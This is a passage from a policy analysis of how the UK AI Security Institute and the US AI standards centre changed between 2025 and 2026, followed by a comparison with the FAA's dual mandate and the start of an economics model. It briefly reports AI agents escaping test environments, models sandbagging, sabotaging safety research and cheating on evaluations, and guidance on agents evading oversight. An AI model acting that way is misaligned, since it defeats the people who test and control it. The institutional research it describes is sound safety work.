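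Ian Hogarth, who had chaired both the taskforce and the institute, replied to the general charge in the press release: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." The record partly supports him. The taskforce had national security specialists on its board from its first months. In May 2024, under the government that founded it, the institute published its first technical report on its tests. The report listed its subjects as cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards, and bias was not among them. The test in which a model gave different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers dates from a few months earlier, so the institute's published testing may have moved away from bias well before Kyle arrived.

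Hogarth's claim is still too strong. Societal impacts were one of the four areas in the first test plans, and in October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on the wider systems of society. Meyer noted that the call covered the manipulation of public opinion and bias in AI used by transport or emergency services. Security was probably the largest part of the institute's work from the start, but it was never the whole remit.

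### What the institute did after the renaming

Less than four weeks after Munich, the institute published its approach to technical remedies for misuse and loss of control. Later in 2025 it built a test for early signs of self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself. It also tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities from testers. By the spring of 2026 it was studying whether models would sabotage safety research. These new tests suggest that the institute was not quietly abandoning its work on loss of control.

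In July 2025, the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the project as a way to understand and reduce risks "such as unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control". The institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding across all its programmes, and Beaumont wrote that these programmes had drawn thousands of proposals. The Alignment Project is some of the best evidence for Kyle's claim, because ministers had little reason to approve a new fund for a subject they wanted the institute to abandon. It may also help alignment research survive, since researchers with grants have a reason to defend it if a later minister loses interest.

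In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, a summary of two years of tests. It covered five subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. The UK government emphasised the first two in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Human influence had come under societal impacts in 2023, and ministers had not mentioned it when they described the new remit. The institute nevertheless ran an experiment on what makes AI systems persuasive, with more than 76,000 participants, and published the results in the journal *Science*. In May 2026 it announced joint research with Microsoft on society's resilience to AI. Meyer's report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" therefore proved too sweeping.

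The institute also took up the new work that Kyle had announced. In July 2025 it took part in an international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, and in December it set out how it would help prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Hacking remained a major subject. One of the institute's exercises simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

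No title in the institute's archive for the rest of 2025 mentions bias or discrimination. In April 2025 the institute awarded 20 of the systemic safety grants it had advertised before the renaming, and some of that research may touch on bias. But the institute's own programme has now left bias out for nearly two years, so on bias the change counts as mission drift. It was also an open change of policy, which Kyle announced and explained to Parliament. The drift was probably small as a share of the institute's effort, given how little it had published on bias by 2025, but there are no public figures for staff time by type of risk.

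### Money, staff and publication

The institute grew throughout this period. In 2023 ministers promised to keep funding it each year until 2030 at the taskforce's 2024–25 level if it could show a continuing need. In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent. If spent in one year, it would nearly triple the institute's £66 million budget, but if spread over four years, it would increase the budget by less than half.

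The package shows that a body's direction is hard to infer from its funding. It also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. In late November the Prime Minister's Office described another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A rise in that total could pay for more research on loss of control or for better security for hospital computers.

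The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. DSIT counted 100 or more in its annual report for 2025–26, so most of them joined after the institute's first six months. James Q. Wilson's theory suggests that such rapid growth could have displaced the founders' priorities. The institute seems to have kept loss of control as a priority, perhaps because the founders who stayed in senior posts chose the new staff.

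It is less clear whether the institute's freedom to publish has changed. In Munich, Kyle instructed it to test models from every country and added that "we can't discuss these results publicly", though Britain would share them with allies. The institute had been withholding sensitive results since 2024, so this may not have been a new restriction. It had published two evaluations of unreleased models jointly with the US centre in late 2024, and in 2026 it was still publishing results on a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its public output shows no clear sign of tighter limits, but outsiders cannot count the reports that went only to ministers or allies.

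### Who runs the institute

Control of the institute has changed more than its budget or publications suggest. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She was to divide her time between the two jobs and report directly to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and to Kyle, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). This gave the institute's research a route to the top of government, but it also meant one of the institute's leaders was serving the politicians whom its findings might embarrass.

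That autumn Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some reporters saw his appointment as further evidence that the institute's purpose was changing. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, described it as a step toward defence and "away from safety". Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment seemed to cement the focus on national security and would probably strengthen links with the intelligence agencies.

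These predictions were reasonable, since the research on American agencies found that appointments changed the agencies' work more than any other tool. But the institute's published work showed no turn away from safety. The Trends Report and the study of sabotage both came out under Beaumont. According to The Star, he named AI's mimicry of human behaviour as a major fear, which is not the first concern one would expect from someone with a narrow view of security. Closer ties with intelligence agencies may have changed the institute's confidential work, which outsiders cannot see.

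Beaumont, an intelligence official, returned to GCHQ in August 2026 after a year in charge, a month after Andy Burnham became prime minister. The institute was then led again by people who had been there at the beginning. Beaumont's successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer, had been head of safety in the original taskforce, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Leung gave up both her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

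Burnham has also brought AI policy closer to himself. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the AI minister attends cabinet, and Burnham is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Ilott, the institute's former head, runs an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The institute has gained influence from the move, but the prime minister could now redirect it more easily.

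Burnham has so far pushed the institute toward safety. In October the AI minister gave it a leading role in British work on technical standards. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, presented this as part of a plan to keep humans in charge of machines. Burnham wants the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, and has offered its expertise to other countries. These extra tasks are a form of mission creep, but they serve the institute's founding purpose. In the letter Burnham published on 30 November, the institute's directors warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported. They also wrote that present safety techniques had "significant limitations".

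### Whether the word "security" protected safety work

On a more favourable view, the renaming protected the institute's research on loss of control. In early 2025 "safety" was an awkward word for a government that wanted growth and good relations with Washington, but few politicians object to security. By classing loss of control as a security risk, Kyle could continue the research under a name that its likely opponents would accept.

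The order of events supports this. The institute published its plan for loss of control within a month of the renaming, and the Alignment Project followed in the summer. The work has continued through a change of prime minister and two changes of director. Kyle also raised the subject with a defence audience, when he could have spoken only about hackers and terrorists.

But there are other explanations for the same events. Wilson would expect researchers who had joined to study loss of control to keep studying it under any name. The leading companies also wanted the work. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to collaborate with the institute on alignment, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. By late 2026, after AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, the prime minister was worried enough about loss of control to raise it himself. The security label would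 matter most if a minister had wanted to cut the research but spared it because it counted as security, and no such case is publicly known.

The persuasion research also fits the argument poorly. Ministers did not mention it in February 2025, and it is less clearly a security matter than bioweapons or hacking, yet it flourished. Bias research, the only part of the founding programme that ministers ruled out by name, is the only part that seems to have disappeared. The minister's explicit instruction may therefore have mattered more than the new name. A later minister who ruled out loss of control just as plainly could probably end the institute's work on it, whatever the institute was called.

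## How the US centre was redirected between 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it and changed its mandate in June 2025. At first these changes seem to have affected the centre's stated purpose more than its daily work. In 2026 the administration intervened more directly. It dropped a new director within days of choosing him, restricted what the centre could publish and put other agencies in charge of classified tests.

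Before Trump returned to office, the institute already had a security aim and, to a lesser degree, a competitiveness aim. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The members were to test models for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Biden's officials also expected the taskforce to help maintain American leadership in AI.

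### The mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

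The mandate makes the centre the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and gives it six tasks. The word "safety" appears in none of them. One task is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The old institute had also drafted guidelines, so this task mostly continued its work.

The centre is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". There is a reasonable case for that phrase, since a small body cannot study everything, and other experts can check a test of a model's hacking or chemistry skills more easily than a forecast about future systems. But officials could also use it to rule out research on dangers that have not yet appeared. The word "unclassified"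 attracted less attention in 2025, but it left room for another agency to take over the classified tests, as the NSA did a year later.

Two of the centre's tasks concern foreign AI. The first is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Tracking adoption has little to do with safety and is closer to trade analysis. The second is to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor in a widely used model would endanger its users wherever the model came from, but the mandate requires this search only for foreign models. However, Lutnick said in his introduction that the department would identify vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems, so staff have some authority to examine American models for the same flaws.

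The centre is to work with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on its tests. Most of these were already in TRAINS. The list is not exclusive, but it includes no consumer protection or civil rights agencies, which would be the natural partners for work on bias.

The centre's task furthest from its founding purpose is to represent American interests abroad. It is to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. Dominance of standards could serve safety if American testers had the best methods and other countries adopted them. Opposing foreign regulation is harder to combine with testing, because if the centre published a finding that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could cite it to support the kind of rule the centre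 is supposed to resist.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and follow its censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

### What continued

TRAINS survived the change of president and grew to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing and researching advanced models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, July 2026). Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment research at OpenAI. The centre's technical papers from this period cover subjects that would have suited the old institute equally well: how to draw statistically sound conclusions from tests, how to monitor AI systems after release, and how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

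The centre also took on work that supported AI adoption. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. NIST announced an initiative to ensure that the next generation of AI "is widely adopted with confidence". These are examples of mission creep and may have taken staff away from other work, but there are no public figures for how the centre divides its time.

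### Directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else.

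Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, so the evidence about the motive is circumstantial. If Transformer is right, the administration rejected a technical expert because of its dispute with his former employer, and his views on safety may have mattered little.

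His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall left in July after about three months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the vacancy (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote in one passage that Fall had resigned, but in another he cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and his predecessor. Other accounts describe a resignation without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

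Research on earlier American agencies found that appointments changed the agencies' work more than other tools did, but at the US centre the turnover in directors probably mattered less than decisions made above them. The administration chose Fall itself, yet officials outside the centre restricted its publications while he was in charge. The turnover may instead have left the centre without a senior person whose main job is to defend it, since Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

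### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a second system for testing AI models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Department of War was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

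The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The order does not mention the centre. The departments had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they designed the system. But the order does not name NIST among the bodies the NSA director is to consult when deciding whether a model is covered. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

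There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which has far more experience of cyberattacks than a small standards office. Some tests also require classified knowledge of the weaknesses in government systems. The order covers only cyber capabilities and leaves testing in biology and chemistry unchanged. But it moved the most prominent part of American model testing to an agency that is used to keeping its findings secret. The NSA's staff also have a different sense of mission, in James Q. Wilson's terms. They are likely to be very good at testing whether a foreign government could use a model to attack a power station, but less interested in whether the model would deceive its users.

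### What the centre still publishes

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings within government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

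Five months later, in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, the centre had "stopped publishing its research". This is too broad. NIST's own list of the centre's publications includes several that came out after the instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| After 16 June | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
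| After 14 August | Report on GLM-5.3 | Another Z.ai model |
| October | Guidance on incidents in training and testing, with the NSA and CISA | AI agents that act outside their instructions |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | How to test whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks |

The centre is still publishing research, guidance and assessments that name Chinese models. It appears to have stopped publishing assessments of American models, but this seems to have happened before June 2026. The last ones it clearly published were the joint tests with the UK institute in late 2024. Since the centre's name changed in June 2025, every model named in the list's summaries of its assessments has come from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI, all Chinese companies. Some of these reports include American models for comparison. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations,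 so the public has seen only a small part of its work.

Confidentiality may explain why the centre withholds some details about American models, but it does not explain why the centre has published no assessments of them. American companies often give the centre confidential access to models they have not yet released. The Z.ai models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the centre needed no permission to test them or discuss the results. But the UK institute works under similar voluntary arrangements with companies and still published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

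The June instruction could have turned this habit into a rule. An exception for Chinese models would make sense if officials were mainly worried about revealing what unreleased American models can do. It would also suit the competitiveness aim, because a report on a rival's weaknesses may help American companies win customers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this argument in a letter sent on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" and pointed out that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

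The centre's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna wrote in August that, according to press reports, the centre had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in these models. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for that research, and a competitiveness motive does not easily explain withholding findings that would have embarrassed a rival. Officials may now have wanted the centre to concentrate on cyberattacks, but no public explanation is available. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the restrictions by 1 September.

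Budd and Khanna both acted after journalists reported on the centre, so unnamed sources who spoke to a newspaper seem to have alerted them. The sources could do this because they knew about an explicit instruction. If the centre's managers had quietly chosen to write fewer reports, there might have been nothing to leak.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The centre also had little influence over the administration's most forceful action on AI safety. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It allowed the models back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) gives these dates and describes the result as a de facto licensing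 system, although Trump's order, signed ten days before the withdrawal, had disclaimed one.

Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president. They included Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI; and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, appears to have had less influence. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Transformer also reported that the centre played only a small part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

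This account comes mainly from one outlet and the Politico reporting it cites, and people inside such a dispute often have an interest in how it is described. It is still plausible, because the centre had no formal role in the decision. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick said the centre would work with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. This gave staff a way to contribute evidence but did not oblige anyone to act on it.

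The episode also complicates any claim that the administration simply put industry first. By forcing a leading American company to withdraw its best models, the administration appeared to put security ahead of competitiveness. The decision may also have been partly a punishment, since the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Published test results would have helped outsiders judge between these explanations, but the centre had been told just a few days earlier not to issue reports.

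### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre reported informally to a White House office. This arrangement brought it closer to the president. Critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

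Britain also moved its institute closer to the centre of government, but did so openly, by transferring it to the Cabinet Office. An informal arrangement is harder to hold to account, because members of Congress cannot easily ask who changed a report if the centre's only superiors on paper are in the Commerce Department. But informal reporting can mean little more than regular phone calls, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has rewritten the centre's results.

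Trump had meanwhile created another body above the centre. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

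Trump said the force would keep America leading the world in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. He also said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, a broader range than the centre's mandate mentions. But an intelligence chief leads it, and Fortune's list of members, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from the Commerce Department. Clayton's group could become the centre's most useful audience, or it could make the centre one of several agencies that supply evidence for decisions others make.

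The centre's role in the testing framework that Trump ordered in June is also unclear. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was developing. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

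### A third name

On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As a result, CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, but the order applied the word to ordinary AI as well.

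*AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order changed the terminology but left existing legal definitions alone. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. NIST updated its main AI page the next day, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some other agencies still used "AI" in early December. The centre's mandate is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

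This renaming therefore changed the centre's purpose much less than the one in 2025. A few weeks later, the centre published substantial work on loss of control in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits or evade human oversight. Events in which an attacker directed the agent do not count. This definition is quite close to the one safety researchers use for loss of control.

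The guidance has ten voluntary practices, ordered from preparing for an incident to reporting it. Developers should build technical controls, watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works. When something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut down the activity and verify that the agent is contained before letting it resume. They should then tell the people affected, the government and the public.

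The mandate's focus on "demonstrable risks" did not rule out this work, since such incidents had already happened. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, and Kimi K3 had left a test environment and reached the open internet in August, according to Khanna's letter. But the guidance builds on established cybersecurity practice, and its ten practices concern preventing, detecting and managing incidents. None is specifically about training a model not to try to escape, which is a central question in alignment research.

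### Money

The administration did all this without cutting the centre's regular budget. Congress appropriated $10 million, and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology, adds $5 million a year for two years. This explains why ABC News gave the budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer counted about $15 million in 2026 and put British funding at almost six times as much.

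Both comparisons are roughly right, because the UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is close to eight times $10 million and six times $15 million. Transformer also reported that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

The annual appropriation has not kept up with the growing number of advanced models to test, and the loan lasts only two years. Bills to write the centre into law would give it more. Until one passes, the centre depends on other agencies for expertise and computing power, which makes it harder for staff to insist on research that those agencies do not want.

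### A more favourable reading

The centre was vulnerable in 2025 because the Biden administration had created it without a statute of its own and put "safety" in its name. Lutnick, who described his changes as a break with the past, could have closed it and moved its staff elsewhere in NIST. Instead, the centre kept much of its technical work and enlarged TRAINS. By 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department removed its web page about these agreements in May without explanation, but nobody has reported that the agreements were cancelled.

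The centre has also gained supporters. Budd and Khanna, who belong to different parties, both defended its work, and OpenAI asked policymakers to strengthen it and give it more money. Daniel Carpenter's research suggests that such varied support can make an agency harder to overrule. But the protection is still weak, because both legislators were asking the administration to reverse decisions it had already made, and a company's support may last only as long as the tests are convenient for it.

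The export controls give some support to the view that closeness to the White House could help the centre. In June 2026 the centre had test results on Anthropic's model, but Trump's advisers settled the matter, and the results seem to have had little influence. A centre that reported directly to those advisers might have had more effect. The White House has also begun to give American tests priority over British ones, as its September request to developers showed, although the NSA may have benefited from this as well as the centre.

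More influence for the centre might not help its safety aim. The advisers would hear its results sooner, but they could also decide which questions it studies. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found some and reported them privately. If so, ministers and companies may be safer, but nobody outside can tell whether the centre examines American models as critically as Chinese ones.

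## What happens when one agency must both promote and protect

The US centre is supposed to look for dangerous flaws in AI models and also to defend American AI companies against foreign regulation, and it belongs to a department whose purpose is commerce. Governments have often combined such tasks. An agency that the law requires both to promote an industry and to keep it safe has a dual mandate. The best-known example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and supervises airlines in the United States. Congress gave it both duties in 1958 and announced in 1996 that it was removing the duty to promote.

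### The FAA before and after 1996

The Federal Aviation Act (U.S. Congress, 1958) listed five matters that the head of the new agency had to treat as in the public interest. One was regulating air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety" and meet the needs of national defence. Another was the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". Congress put development and safety in the same clause and did not rank them. This was less odd in 1958 than it looks now, because passenger jets were just entering service in the United States and fear of crashes kept many people from flying. Legislators could therefore see safety as another way to help the industry grow.

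The wording became a political problem in May 1996, when ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators as cargo, and they started a fire in a hold that had no smoke detector. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but makes no rules, partly blamed the FAA for not requiring detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The FAA had considered requiring them years earlier but decided that the expected benefit didn't justify the cost. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* recounts that critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that some legal scholars thought its two duties incompatible. But American regulators with no promotional duty also compare costs with benefits, so the FAA's decision is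 only weak evidence that the dual mandate was at fault.

On 18 June the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety and only safety". That October, Congress changed the law in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate".

| Subject | Before October 1996 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of safety | None given | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
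| Purpose of regulation | To promote the "development and safety" of air commerce | To promote its safety |
| The industry | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
| Head's general duty | To encourage civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

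Congress therefore removed the word "promoting" but left "encouraging and developing", and it added new technology to what the FAA should encourage. That wording is still in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. A separate section kept "promotion" in its heading, *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* (2019).

Members of Congress described the change differently. In the Congressional Record, one senator said it would settle the matter "once and for all" and let the FAA concentrate on safety alone, and another complained that the old law had in effect told the agency to promote air commerce "but keep an eye on safety as well". But the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text wrote that they did not intend to require any change in the FAA's "current organization or functions", and that they wanted to address "any public perceptions"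 of a conflict. They apparently believed that the FAA already put safety first and that the public needed reassurance. The section did not move staff, close offices or change how the agency judged its managers.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturers do some of the checking. For a new design, the company and the FAA agree on a plan that lists the regulations the aircraft must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA decides for itself whether the design meets some of these regulations and delegates the other decisions to company engineers called authorised representatives, who examine drawings and test results on the agency's behalf. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, large manufacturers could choose these representatives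 themselves, though the FAA still issues the final certificate.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process between 2012 and March 2017, as the company raced to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing another 157.

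The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, traced part of the failure to delegation. In 2013 one of the authorised representatives agreed to Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but did not report them to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four. The company had no legal duty to report the result.

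According to the House Transportation Committee, career officials documented cases in which FAA specialists found a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers overruled them at Boeing's request. A draft staff survey from February 2020 found that many employees thought senior safety officials were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". The committee's staff described this as regulatory capture.

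Other inquiries were less critical of delegation itself. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound overall and delegation should continue, with improvements. These findings are compatible with the House staff's account of what went wrong, but they suggest the narrower remedy of making sure the FAA learns what the company's engineers know.

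Congress mostly chose that remedy. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information to the FAA. It gave the agency a say in who could serve as company representatives and allowed it to fine supervisors who interfered with them. It also restricted the FAA from delegating decisions about critical new features until its staff had reviewed the assumptions behind them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it, and the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, later told senators that his agency had been "too hands-off". But that was a manufacturing fault, and the 2020 reforms mainly concerned design approval.

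### Whether deleting the words changed the agency

The 1996 amendment seems to have had little effect on how the FAA dealt with manufacturers. Nine years after Congress made safety the highest priority, the agency gave companies more control over the people who certified their aircraft. After 24 years, many FAA staff still thought their leaders were too concerned with business. But nobody can show what the FAA would have done under the old wording, and even a regulator devoted entirely to safety could have missed a danger that Boeing concealed. The amendment was also very mild. Its drafters said they wanted no change in the agency's functions and left half of the promotional language in place, so its apparent failure is weak evidence of what a stronger one might have done.

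AI safety institutes also seem to respond more to specific instructions than to general statements of priorities. The US centre's technical work at first changed little under its new mandate, whereas the UK institute's work on bias seems to have stopped once ministers ruled it out by name. Staff have to decide what a general statement means for their work, but they can't easily misread an instruction to start or stop a particular task. Deleting "dominance" from the US centre's mandate would therefore probably matter less than ordering it to publish its assessments of American models.

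### Why effort moves toward the goal that is easier to measure

An economic model explains how an agency can neglect safety even if everyone in it wants to prevent accidents. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how to reward someone with several tasks when some are hard to measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test leaves out.

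In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect measure of the work on each task, and pays a fixed wage, β, plus a bonus of αᵢ for each point on measure i. If the errors in the measures are unrelated, the arrangement is worth this much to the worker:

β + Σ αᵢμᵢ − C − ½r Σ αᵢ²σᵢ²

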